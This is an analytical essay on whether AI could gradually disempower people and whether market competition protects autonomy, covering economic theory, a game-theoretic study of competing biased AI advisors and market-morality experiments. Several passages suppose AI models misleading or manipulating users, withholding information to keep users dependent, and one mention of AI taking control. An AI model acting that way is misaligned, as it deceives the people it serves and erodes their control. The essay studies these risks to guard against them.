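Competition has pressured societies to adopt new technology before. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of Japan, which largely eliminated firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and kept a social order dominated by samurai for more than 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to take up guns again, along with Western customs and institutions that its elite had rejected. Farming fed more people than hunting and gathering, so farming societies gradually killed off hunter-gatherers who didn't adopt it. Countries that didn't industrialise fell behind those that did, regardless of their views on industrialisation.

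*Technological Change and the International System* examined two centuries of data and found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states, because leaders fear attack or coercion. Spruyt (1994) argues in *Institutional selection in international relations* that sovereign states had advantages over other political forms partly because they were better at waging war. MacInnes, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, concludes that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

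These cases show that competition can override a society's values, but not that it usually leaves people worse off. The same rivalry between states that spread guns and factories also gave rulers reasons to educate people and extend the vote, because educated and loyal citizens were useful. And Japan kept its order for two centuries when no rival forced it to change, so restraint can last if the main competitors agree to it. Clarke and Whittlestone think AI might help them agree, for instance by making their promises more credible. But they also point out that competition between human beings can lower well-being only so far, because people need a minimum of it to keep working, and AI workers might not.

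### Would votes, property and customers be enough?

Many people already live without anyone needing their work. Pensioners draw on savings and public money for decades, and politicians compete for their votes. Governments also pay to care for people who will never hold a job, which is hard to explain if states invest only in those who can repay them. An unemployed person has the same vote as an engineer, so a jobless majority could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Shareholders would still own those companies and could replace managers who stopped serving them. Production also has to be for somebody, and if people own the firms and spend the profits, their wishes still direct the economy even though they do no work.

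The main reply is that these rights depend on people to enforce them. Pensions depend on tax officials, judges and police officers who expect to retire themselves, and on a working population that would object if the state stopped paying. In a society run by people who are needed, some people can live securely without being needed, as pensioners do, but this doesn't show that everyone could. If AI did the work of the police and the courts, an official who wanted to ignore an election would no longer need thousands of people to cooperate.

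Property may not preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. It is partly comforting that the aristocrats did not become destitute, but most people own far less than they did. If a small group of shareholders directs production, humans are still in charge, but equality of standing has suffered. Competition also puts pressure on owners, because those who spend their profits on human wants build wealth more slowly than those who reinvest them and leave the decisions to AI.

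This reply doesn't prove that rights would fail. AI police might enforce the law more faithfully than human police do, if their instructions came from courts and a legislature that citizens controlled. The outcome depends heavily on timing, because people have the most power to secure that control while employers and governments still need them. This is why *Position* calls for passing its tax before governments lose their reason to care.

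Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence leads to another and hardly anyone fights back. But people have often resisted disruptive technology, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries also differ, so a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely. The European Union's labour protections, for example, might soften the shock.

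Jedlička is right that the scenario needs a better account of conflict. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Jedlička concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance is therefore much more promising while employers still need workers than afterwards. There may also be little time for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, while people and their institutions would speed up far less.

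### What the argument depends on

The argument depends on AI replacing people in almost all essential work, including in the army and the civil service. If some essential work still required people, they could refuse to do it. It is unclear how much work would have to remain to give them leverage, and rising wages wouldn't show that enough remained. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

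People could lose influence as a group even if every AI system were well designed and did exactly what its owner asked. This could also happen without a monopoly. A monopolist could afford to keep people in charge, while a firm with a thousand rivals might not. Breaking up large AI companies could therefore make this problem worse, even if it helped with others.

The argument also does not strictly depend on profit. Two governments with publicly owned AI would face the same pressure to remove slow human commanders from their armies. The argument is therefore against unrestrained competition in a world where people are replaceable. Most people would first encounter that competition through market-optimised AI.

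Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely it is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but severe outcome, and thinks AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. A different doubt came from a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, who had trouble worrying about jobs because they thought an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to take control by itself.

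### How to tell whether it is happening

People can hand a task to AI without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. They lose authority permanently only if they can no longer do either. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure disempowerment, but most of the results could have other explanations.

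| Sign | What it could mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The labour share falls | Firms need workers less | Trade, weaker unions or higher rents |
| AI makes more major company decisions and spends more money unsupervised | Managers are losing control | Managers delegate but can still overrule it |
| AI produces more of what people read and watch | People have less say over culture | People choose it and can easily switch |
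| Laws become too complex for people to follow without AI | Citizens can't scrutinise the state | Technology and trade need more detailed rules |
| Governments rely more on taxes from AI firms | The state needs citizens less | AI firms are simply profitable |

Attempts to reverse course would provide the most informative evidence. The argument would look much stronger if voters backed a costly restriction on AI firms and the government repeatedly failed to impose it, or if companies that restored human control kept going bankrupt. It would look weaker if governments came to depend on AI revenue and voters still won expensive fights against the companies that supplied it.

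## The case that markets and competition protect these values

Defenders of markets share one of the worries behind gradual disempowerment: a person who depends on someone more powerful has little control over their own life. They think competition protects people by giving them somewhere else to go. Economists and philosophers made this argument long before AI, and a group of computer scientists has now proved a version of it for competing AI models.

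### Commerce and dependence

In Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith credited commerce and manufacturing with bringing "the liberty and security of individuals" to much of Europe's rural population, who had lived in "servile dependency upon their superiors". He considered this by far the most important effect of commerce, and the least noticed.

His explanation starts with a medieval lord whose land yields more food than his household can eat. Since there is little to buy, the lord uses the surplus to feed retainers and tenants, who obey him because they have no other livelihood. Once merchants offer him jewellery and fine clothes, he prefers to spend the surplus on himself, so he dismisses the retainers and grants his tenants long leases in return for higher rents. The craftsmen who make the jewellery depend on him much less than the retainers did, because they have hundreds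 of other customers.

Smith also thought that dependence corrupts people. In his lectures, excerpted in AdamSmithWorks' *Part II*, he noted that almost nobody in Glasgow had more than one servant, and that Glasgow had fewer capital crimes than Edinburgh. A comparison of two cities is weak evidence, since they differed in many other ways.

Commerce has also made dependence worse. American cotton plantations sold to a competitive world market, which made owning slaves more profitable. Trade helped the country people Smith described because, unlike slaves, they could legally take their work elsewhere.

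Smith's story has an uncomfortable parallel with AI. The lords stopped needing their retainers, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to stop needing workers. The retainers could become free rather than destitute only because other people wanted their work.

### Keeping economic and political power apart

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a government that runs the whole economy controls the means to everything its citizens want to do, including opposing it. He thought even a very rich employer has less power over people than a minor official who can use the force of the state.

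Milton Friedman made this an argument about checks and balances. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, an essay first published in 1961, Friedman (1981) asks how a socialist society could let people campaign for capitalism. Even if its leaders wanted to allow it, the campaigners would depend on the state for their living, because the state would be everybody's employer. Friedman also thought economic power was easier to spread than political power, because a country can have only one president but can gain new millionaires without losing existing ones.

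Milton Friedman knew of no society with a large measure of political freedom that did not also have a mostly private economy. He accepted that capitalism isn't enough by itself, since Fascist Italy, Fascist Spain and Czarist Russia all had private enterprise without political freedom. One of his examples also suggests that the market and popular opposition protected each other. After the Second World War, Britain's Labour government gave itself powers over which jobs people could take, but it hardly used them and then repealed them because the public objected.

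The main objection is that rich companies can turn economic power into political power. Makris and Lubinski, who write on competition law, give Uber as an example. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed capping the number of Uber's vehicles, the company added a "DeBlasio" feature to its app that let users send city officials an objection by tapping a button. Makris and Lubinski trace the worry about companies' political power to the Ordoliberals, economists and lawyers who had watched the Weimar Republic fail. The Ordoliberals thought that private interests could capture public institutions if nobody limited their economic power.

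The Ordoliberals wanted more competition and saw competition law as part of a free country's constitution. They agreed with Friedman that dispersed power protects people, but doubted that markets keep power dispersed without help. Much therefore depends on whether AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can.

### Whether competition punishes prejudice

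Competition might also protect equality of standing by making prejudice expensive. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as a cost to the employer. Suppose white workers earn $100 a day and equally productive black workers earn $80 because many employers refuse to hire them. An employer who hires only white workers then pays 25% more for the same work. Unprejudiced rivals can charge less and expand, and their competition for black workers raises those workers' wages. With enough such rivals, the wage gap should disappear.

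Job discrimination lasted for generations in the American South. South Carolina's textile mills competed in a national market, yet they hired very few black workers for decades. The economists James Heckman and Brook Payner found in 1989 that the black share of these jobs rose sharply only in the mid-1960s, when the federal government began to act against discrimination.

Becker's defenders can reply that the law had blocked competition. From 1915, South Carolina barred its mills from letting black and white workers share a room. Jennifer Roback's history of segregated streetcars (1986) shows that companies in several Southern cities resisted segregation laws because separate compartments cost them money. So the profit motive pushed against segregation, but it was too weak to overcome governments that required it.

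Becker's theory also has a limit that matters for AI. Competition penalises a firm for its own prejudices, but if its customers are prejudiced, the firm earns more by indulging them, and competition then rewards discrimination.

### The freedom to leave

Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers (the name refers to the Roman republic, not the American party) define freedom as not being at anyone's mercy. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. On this view, being able to leave protects people even if they never do. An employer whose staff could all find equally good jobs tomorrow can't treat them badly for long, whatever the employer's character. Friedman makes the same point about customers, who are protected because they can buy from other sellers. Likewise, someone who can easily move to another AI assistant doesn't have to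 trust the company that makes their current one.

In the best-known reply, *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argues that many American workers live under a kind of dictatorship at work, where a boss can search them, restrict their toilet breaks and fire them for what they say in their free time. If most employers claim the same powers, a worker who leaves one boss ends up under another. She compares the defence that workers can quit with the claim that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. She also argues that Smith and other early egalitarians, writing before the factory system put many people under a boss, favoured markets because they expected most people to work for themselves.

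Anderson's objection is strongest where leaving is hard or the alternatives are all alike. Robert Taylor, who defends markets on republican grounds in *Exit Left* (2017), wants the state to make leaving easier, for example by giving people money to live on while they look for something better. That would help a worker much less if no other employer wanted to hire them, though they could still choose between sellers while they had money to spend.

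### The first welfare theorem

The most precise result in favour of markets is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which is that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given and buys the best things they can afford, and supply equals demand. The outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

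For the proof, let p be the prices and xᵢ the basket of goods that person i ends up with. Suppose the economy could provide other baskets, x′ᵢ, that made at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

1. Anyone who prefers their new basket could not have afforded it, or they would have bought it. So for them p·x′ᵢ > p·xᵢ.
2. Anyone who likes both baskets equally must find that the new one costs at least as much. If it were cheaper, they could have bought it, spent the change on a little extra, and ended up better off than they are now. So for them p·x′ᵢ ≥ p·xᵢ.
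3. Adding everyone together, the new baskets cost more in total: Σp·x′ᵢ > Σp·xᵢ.
4. But firms are already making as much profit as they can at these prices, so nothing else the economy could produce is worth more in total: Σp·x′ᵢ ≤ Σp·xᵢ. This contradicts step 3, so the better baskets can't exist.

The theorem rules out waste but not unfairness. If one person owns all ten loaves in a village and wants to eat them, leaving nine neighbours hungry is Pareto efficient, because feeding them would leave the owner with less to eat. A companion theorem shows that, under further assumptions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Equality of condition therefore depends on political decisions about redistribution.

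The first welfare theorem also needs strong assumptions. Everything that matters to people must have a price or an owner, which rules out externalities, and no buyer or seller can be big enough to influence prices.

### Whether the theorem survives when AI makes choices

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that the theorem also assumes something economists usually leave unstated, which is that people make choices and tools don't. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) The theorem takes each person's preferences as given, which fails if an AI changes what people want. It also assumes that whoever makes a choice is the one whose welfare depends on it, which fails if an AI shops for its owner.

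In Perrier's version, a person's welfare W(x, r, s) depends on their goods x, on rights r that affect their autonomy, and on institutions s, such as courts and rules against manipulation. Perrier proves that a competitive equilibrium is still efficient if the usual assumptions hold along with several new ones:

- Society decides before trading starts whose welfare counts, including whether any AI's does.
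- Every right that matters to people's autonomy has a price, an owner or legal protection.
- An AI that acts for someone pursues that person's welfare, or some cost, such as liability, steers it back to the choices the person would want.
- Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without compensating them or answering to rules that govern it.
- Buyers can check where a product comes from, how good it is and who is liable for it.

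Perrier also works out how much an owner can lose by relying on an unfaithful AI. If the AI's score for each option is always within a certain amount of the owner's, the owner loses at most twice that amount. Suppose a shopping assistant's scores can be off by up to 5 points out of 100. The owner would score one laptop 80 and another 71, but the assistant scores them 75 and 76 and buys the second. The owner loses 9 points, under the limit of 10. A small bias therefore does limited damage, as long as the assistant can't change what its owner wants.

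Perrier's case of manipulation, in which a company sells a useful service cheaply while shaping its customers' attention and preferences, is harder for markets to handle. Supply meets demand and the price looks good, but it leaves out what customers lose through the manipulation. In another case, AI-generated certificates become so convincing that buyers can't tell authentic goods from fraudulent ones, so both sell at the same price.

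When one of the conditions fails, the market may still avoid waste, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perrier accepts that these are familiar kinds of market failure, but expects AI to make them much more common. A tax or liability rule that made a company pay for the harm its manipulation causes could restore that guarantee.

Perrier's theorem brings self-determination into economics, but it doesn't show that markets produce it. The theorem compares outcomes while holding legally assigned and protected rights fixed, so an economy could pass the test even if those rights were very limited. The law has to protect people's rights before the theorem can support the case for markets.

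### AI models whose biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument that competition can make AI serve people. It examines whether a user could get the benefits of a perfectly loyal AI when every AI on the market is biased.

In their model, a user has to choose an action without knowing some fact, such as which drug suits a patient. Several providers want to influence that choice, and each releases an AI model that has more information than the user and answers according to a fixed rule. The user learns how the AI models behave, consults them, and then acts.

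The result depends on a condition that the paper calls approximate market alignment. There must be weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to one, such that for every action a and every state of the world y:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u measures how good the outcome is for the user, U₁ to Uₖ measure how good it is for each provider, and c is a constant. The condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests is within ε of the user's. No single provider's interests have to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

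The paper's example is a doctor who consults models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. With two companies, A and B, the right drug might be worth 80 points to the doctor and the wrong one 60. Each company starts from the doctor's value for the drug she prescribes, then adds 20 if the drug is its own or subtracts 20 if it is its rival's.

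| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's score | Company A's score | Company B's score | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| A | B | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| B | A | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | B | 80 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

Company A always prefers its own drug, even for patients who need B, and company B does the reverse. Because every sale one company makes is a sale the other loses, the two biases cancel, and the average of the companies' scores matches the doctor's score exactly.

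Suppose half the patients need each drug, neither model reveals which, and the doctor prescribes A to everyone. She averages 70, company A averages 90 and company B averages 50. Company B can do better by releasing an honest model. The doctor would switch to it, and she and company B would each average 80.

The same reasoning rules out every other way of misleading her. The companies' scores always add up to twice the doctor's. If she averages less than 80, their combined score averages less than 160, so at least one of them averages less than 80. That company could get 80 by releasing an honest model instead. An outcome can therefore last only if the doctor gets the full 80.

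### The three results

Collina and colleagues prove three general versions of this, all for Nash equilibria, situations in which no provider can gain by changing only its own model.

In the first, the user consults all the models. If a perfectly loyal AI could have led the user to the best possible action, the user does almost as well with the biased ones, losing at most 2ε. When the biases cancel perfectly, as in the doctor's case, ε is zero and the user loses nothing.

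The second result allows for a less calculating user, who honestly reports their current beliefs to each model and usually picks the action that looks best. This user also does nearly as well as possible, with some further loss from their mistakes and imperfect communication. The result requires the user's knowledge and the AI's to overlap in such a way that learning one makes the other less informative.

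In the third version, the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one. The user again loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly loyal AI, and this result needs no assumption about what each party knows. This version is probably the closest to how people and companies choose AI products now.

This works only if the providers respond to one another. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence identifies every innocent client but also presents half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge averages 1.67 points instead of 2, even though the lawyers' interests add up exactly to the judge's. Someone who seeks advice from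 several AIs with opposing biases is therefore safe only if the providers also stand to gain by correcting one another.

### How well the condition holds in tests

The researchers first tested whether a weighted mix of AI models matches a user's judgement better than any single model. They had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection as an ordinary person with common sense would, and treated those scores as the user's. They then made 100 imperfect versions of the model by rewording its instructions. The best weighted mix had about 52% less error than the best single version.

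For MovieLens, a database of film ratings, they compared 100 versions with the average ratings of real viewers. The best mix cut the error by 71% when the weights had to add up to one, and by about 75% without that constraint. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so the weights mattered. In both tests the results were similar when the models started from very different roles, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

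They also compared the answers of nine language models with those of randomly chosen respondents to American opinion polls on subjects such as gender, race and climate. Weighted mixes of the models again usually came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did.

These tests support the idea that a varied group of models covers people's views better than one model can, but they provide much weaker evidence about companies with products to sell. In the ETHICS test, a language model played the part of the person. Rewording instructions also tends to produce scattered errors, which averaging easily reduces, while companies with the same business model may all err in the same direction. The theorems depend on the largest error across all actions and situations, but the tests measured average error.

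The researchers also simulated the game in which the user picks the best model, with up to six providers and only a few possible actions. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's results, which suggests that even a little competition can help.

### When every provider wants the same thing

The condition implies that competition can't remove a bias that all the providers share. Suppose each provider earns more the more people use AI. The doctor can now handle a case alone or hand it to a model. With the model, she scores 70 on every case. Alone, she scores 80 on half the cases and 50 on the other half. She can't find out which kind of case she has without using a model.

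In this example, a user would average 75 points with honest advice about when to use a model and when to work alone. Without that advice, she uses a model for every case and averages 70, because she would average only 65 by always working alone. In each case, every provider's payoff is her score, plus 20 points if she uses a model. If all the providers stay silent, each averages 90. If one of them tells her when to work alone, its average falls to 85, so no provider has a reason to tell her.

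Adding more providers doesn't help, because any average of them still contains the extra 20 points. The constant c doesn't help enough either, since the bonus applies to only one of the two actions. The smallest possible ε is 10, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only 75 − 20 = 55, less than she would get with no AI.

This outcome is avoidable. If two providers were already honest, neither could gain by going silent alone, because the doctor would use the other. A single provider with the opposite interest could also end the silence. A company that charges a flat fee and pays for the computing power behind every answer may want its customers to use AI less. If it loses 20 points each time the doctor hands over a case, its bias cancels another provider's, and it gains by telling her the truth. So a market with three different business models may protect users better than one with thirty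 companies that all sell advertising.

There is good reason to expect some shared bias. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues that a developer whose revenue depends on attention and retention has a reason to move users towards preferences that are easier for it to satisfy. This is worse than anything in the model of Collina and colleagues, where providers can change what users believe but not what they want. Their theorem therefore assumes the protection from manipulation that Perrier lists as a condition.

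*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that consulting AI made people's choices more accurate on average when there was a right answer. It also found little evidence that market forces or users' own choices push sycophancy in a more harmful direction. This is reassuring about flattery, but a company could avoid flattering its users and still encourage them to hand over too much. The study also says the effects may be worse in areas tied to people's identity, such as politics.

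### Users who want different things

The original theorems cover a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend them to users who want different things. If providers can offer each user a different model, and a version of the averaging condition holds for every user, then each user does about as well as they would with a loyal AI that knows what all the relevant providers know. This result doesn't require any provider to care about users equally.

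If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely. In the paper's example, one provider would like to inform the first of two users but cares more about keeping the second uninformed, and its rival wants the reverse. Since each provider must tell both users the same thing, both providers stay silent and both users lose. If they could offer each user a separate model, each provider would inform the user it wants to inform. A stronger condition can restore the guarantee with a single public model, but adding a user with unusual interests can make it fail again.

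This is a problem for people who hope open-weight models will protect users, because everyone who downloads such a model gets the same one. The stronger guarantee applies to companies that remember their users and build profiles of them. The PALS survey lists privacy from companies as a possible requirement of a free life, so users may have to give up some self-determination to gain this protection.

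The protection may also be uneven. Using the same kind of polling data, Collina and colleagues found that mixes of language models matched some groups' answers less well than others'. Among political groups, very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest to match. Mormon and Jewish respondents relied heavily on a few models, so they could lose more than others if one of those models left the market.

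### People who are not the customer

Even at its strongest, this guarantee covers only the user. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it provides direct alignment but not social alignment. If a campaign manager wants to mislead voters, competition between providers helps the manager get an AI that misleads them well. The harm to the voters is an externality that the averaging condition leaves out.

The guarantee also doesn't address equality of condition. Users in the model pay nothing and can consult any provider, so the model can't show what happens to people who can't afford good AI. The guarantee doesn't change who owns what either. A landlord and a tenant could each have a perfectly loyal assistant, and the tenant would still have to move out if the landlord lawfully refused to renew the lease.

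## What markets did to people's values before AI

Both sides of the dispute assume that markets change what people value, but they disagree about how. A society full of AI markets might stop caring about equality if trading makes people care less about harming others, or come to care about it more if trading teaches people to deal fairly with strangers. Economists have tested both ideas, mostly by running laboratory experiments on students and comparing societies that trade to different degrees.

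### The mouse experiment

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people take money in exchange for a mouse's death. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died without the experiment, so each person who refused the money saved one.

Some participants decided alone whether to take €10. Others bargained in pairs, and if the "buyer" and "seller" agreed on how to split €20, they got the money and the mouse died. A third group traded in a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013).

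Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the money. In the paired market, 72% of the 36 sellers were willing to accept €10 or less at least once in ten rounds, as were about 76% of sellers in the larger market. When the goods had no moral significance, the market made little difference. Falk's explanation, in the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that traders can tell themselves "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

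In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) object that Falk and Szech labelled their treatments the wrong way round. Shoppers rarely haggle; they see a fixed price and decide whether to pay it, as the people deciding alone did. Breyer and Weimann also point out that about the same share of mice died in both settings, 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% when they bargained in pairs.

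Falk and Szech replied that a mouse in the paired market died only if two people agreed. They calculated that if 45.9% of people are willing, both members of a pair should be willing only 21.1% of the time, so 47.7% is a large increase. But that calculation is wrong, because someone who wants €12 can still make a deal with someone who will settle for €8. The right benchmark is above 21.1%, and nobody knows by how much, so the number of dead mice doesn't show whether the market made people more willing to let a mouse die.

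### Market or repetition?

The people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. They gave 404 people in Zurich a choice between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some decided outside a market and others bargained in pairs. In each setting, some played once and others ten times. The table gives the share who were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

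| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| In a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one, as Falk and Szech did, reproduces their result almost exactly, though nearly all of the increase comes from repetition. But each figure is based on only about 100 people, so a market effect of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

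The average choice hardly changed over the ten rounds, so repetition didn't make people steadily less generous. About 40% of those who decided ten times outside a market gave the same answer every time, and they were as generous as people who decided once. Among the rest, whose answers varied, nine in ten gave up the donation for little money at least once, but only 42% did so even in their most generous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have felt one good deed entitled them to a later bad one. Counting each person's worst round also explains part of the increase, but not all of it, because 57% of this group were still willing to give up the donation for little money in their typical round.

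### When someone else will do it anyway

In these experiments, a trader who refused to deal usually prevented some harm, but in many real markets a rival can make the sale instead. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) tested how much this matters in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. They used markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine.

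They first compared traders limited to one unit per round with people who decided alone the same number of times. Over four rounds, about 89% of the traders cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less at least once, against 59% of those deciding alone. The market therefore had an effect beyond repetition, contrary to what Bartling and colleagues found. These markets had different rules and more traders, which may explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it does.

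The main result was that traders made more of the possible trades when each could serve the whole market. They made 99% of them, as people who cared nothing about the vaccines would, compared with between 75% and 78% when there was a limit on how much each could trade. The last few trades gave a buyer and a seller only 20 cents to share, but 83% of people still tried to make them, compared with 16% in the market where each person could trade one unit.

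When Ziegler and colleagues filled the market with people of middling generosity, 99.8% of the trades still went ahead, so the result didn't depend on a few ruthless traders taking over the business that others refused. They also told some traders about an earlier session in which most people had been active, and others about one in which nobody had. Among traders who moved first, about 70% of those told about the active session tried to trade, compared with 44% of those told about the inactive one. Traders' beliefs about whether someone else would step in clearly influenced their decisions.

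The traders still thought what they were doing was wrong. They rated cancelling a donation for €1 as somewhat inappropriate at best, and they were no more lenient in the unlimited market than in the limited ones, though slightly more lenient in markets than outside them. This looks much more like people getting less of something they value than ceasing to value it. It also strengthens the case for regulation, since a rule that bound everybody would hold the traders to a standard they already accept.

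Falk and Szech took falling prices in their larger market as another sign of moral decay. But *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2019) found that prices depend mostly on how the market is set up, and that people's morals show in how much they trade. Markets don't always drive out ethical products. In an earlier experiment described by Ziegler and colleagues, fair and unfair products sold side by side, although Swiss consumers chose the fair one 14 percentage points less often in the market than when deciding alone.

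### Forty-five experiments at once

Researchers can deal with conflicting experiments by running many of them together. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an online test of whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to the tests. In one test, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed at a dull task and then decided how much to give to charity.

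On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% interval 0.027 to 0.144). A randomly chosen person from the competitive version would behave worse than one from the ordinary version about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect varied widely across the 45 designs, one of which produced clear evidence that competition improved behaviour. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment of this kind could plausibly show anything from a moderate harm to a smaller benefit. The mouse experiment therefore deserves much less weight than its fame suggests, and the same caution applies to any single re-test.

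These were also tests of competition, and most involved no buying or selling. One team reported in The Conversation (2023) that only the losers of its contest became more dishonest. If that result held up, it would matter for equality, because a market with a few large winners produces many losers. But the team found the pattern by exploring the data afterwards, and nobody had yet replicated it.

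### Fairness in societies that trade

A laboratory market lasts an hour or two, so it can't show what happens to people who grow up with trade. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) visited 15 societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers, and had over 2,000 people play games with real money. In the simplest game, one person receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous partner. They measured how much each community relied on markets by the share of calories its people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered.

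In two projects covering 24 societies, people in communities that bought more of their food shared more evenly, even after allowing for income, wealth, education and community size, according to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* notes that in one comparison of small communities, the most generous and trusting was a rural American town, the only one in a fully market-based society. It also describes another study in which the link was weak.

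The pattern alone can't show that markets made people fairer. Traders may prefer to deal with communities that are already fair, or fair-minded people may move to where the markets are. Evidence from 57 Ethiopian communities, where customary land rights tie people to one place, counts against the second explanation but not the first. Henrich's team also found that belonging to a world religion was associated with fairer offers in some of the games, so markets were at most one of several influences.

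Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same link in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Enke counted the ideas connected with trade and money in each society's stories, then compared this with ideas about morality. Enke measured universalism, the view that moral rules apply to strangers as well as to one's own group, by counting words such as "justice", "equality" and "tolerance" towards it and words such as "family", "homeland" and "obedience" against it.

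A society one standard deviation higher on the market measure was about 0.4 higher on universalism and on trust, and 0.3 higher on helpfulness. The link remained when Enke compared only societies less than 100 kilometres apart. But markets are not a strong predictor of universalism. They explain about 5% of the differences that remain after accounting for continent and the number of recorded stories.

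To test whether market exposure makes societies more universalist, Enke used two features of geography that encourage trade: being near an old trade route, and being where different environments meet, so that neighbours have different things to exchange. Societies are unlikely to have settled in such places because of their moral values. The differences in market exposure predicted by geography are also associated with universalism, and the estimated effect is three to four times larger than in the simple comparison.

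That jump could mean the simple comparison understates the effect, because folklore is a crude measure of trade. It could also mean that geography shapes morals in ways other than through trade. Trade routes carried religions as well as goods, and Enke's own checks show that belief in a moralising god is associated with the same values. Counting words also doesn't separate stories that praise equality from stories that mock it. Enke calls the causal evidence tentative, and in an article for the IMF (2025) also attributes much of universalist morality to looser family networks.

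The laboratory and folklore results can both be right. People in Henrich's games were fair to a partner, while participants in the market experiments harmed a mouse, a patient or a child who had no part in the deal. A trading society might teach its members to treat strangers as equals and still give them an excuse for harming bystanders.

### Markets and democracy

Milton Friedman's claim that political freedom needs a mostly private economy has held up fairly well. No country has kept competitive elections for long after abolishing private business, although India remained a democracy for decades with heavy state planning. But a market economy doesn't guarantee political freedom. Singapore became rich through trade under one dominant party, Chile freed its markets under a military dictator, and China has had decades of market growth without national elections.

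Markets could also help democracy by making countries richer. Przeworski and Limongi (1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. They found much less evidence that growth turns dictatorships into democracies. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) followed countries over time and found that those that grew richer did not become more democratic as a result. Prosperity seems to protect collective self-determination where people already have it, but it doesn't reliably create it.

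### How much carries over to AI

The excuse that someone else will do it probably carries over best to AI. The traders in those experiments were anonymous, so reputation played no part, and the victims lost out without being outwitted. An engineer who thinks a manipulative feature is wrong can likewise reason that a rival will release it anyway. Software also resembles the market in which one trader could serve everyone, because a firm can copy a model for new customers as long as it has the computing power. If only two or three firms could build such a product, the excuse would be weaker, because one firm's refusal would make a real difference.

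The limited markets did not reach full trade because some people had qualms. If AI agents did the trading, those qualms would limit trade only if developers had built something like them into the agents, or if owners had told the agents to hold back.

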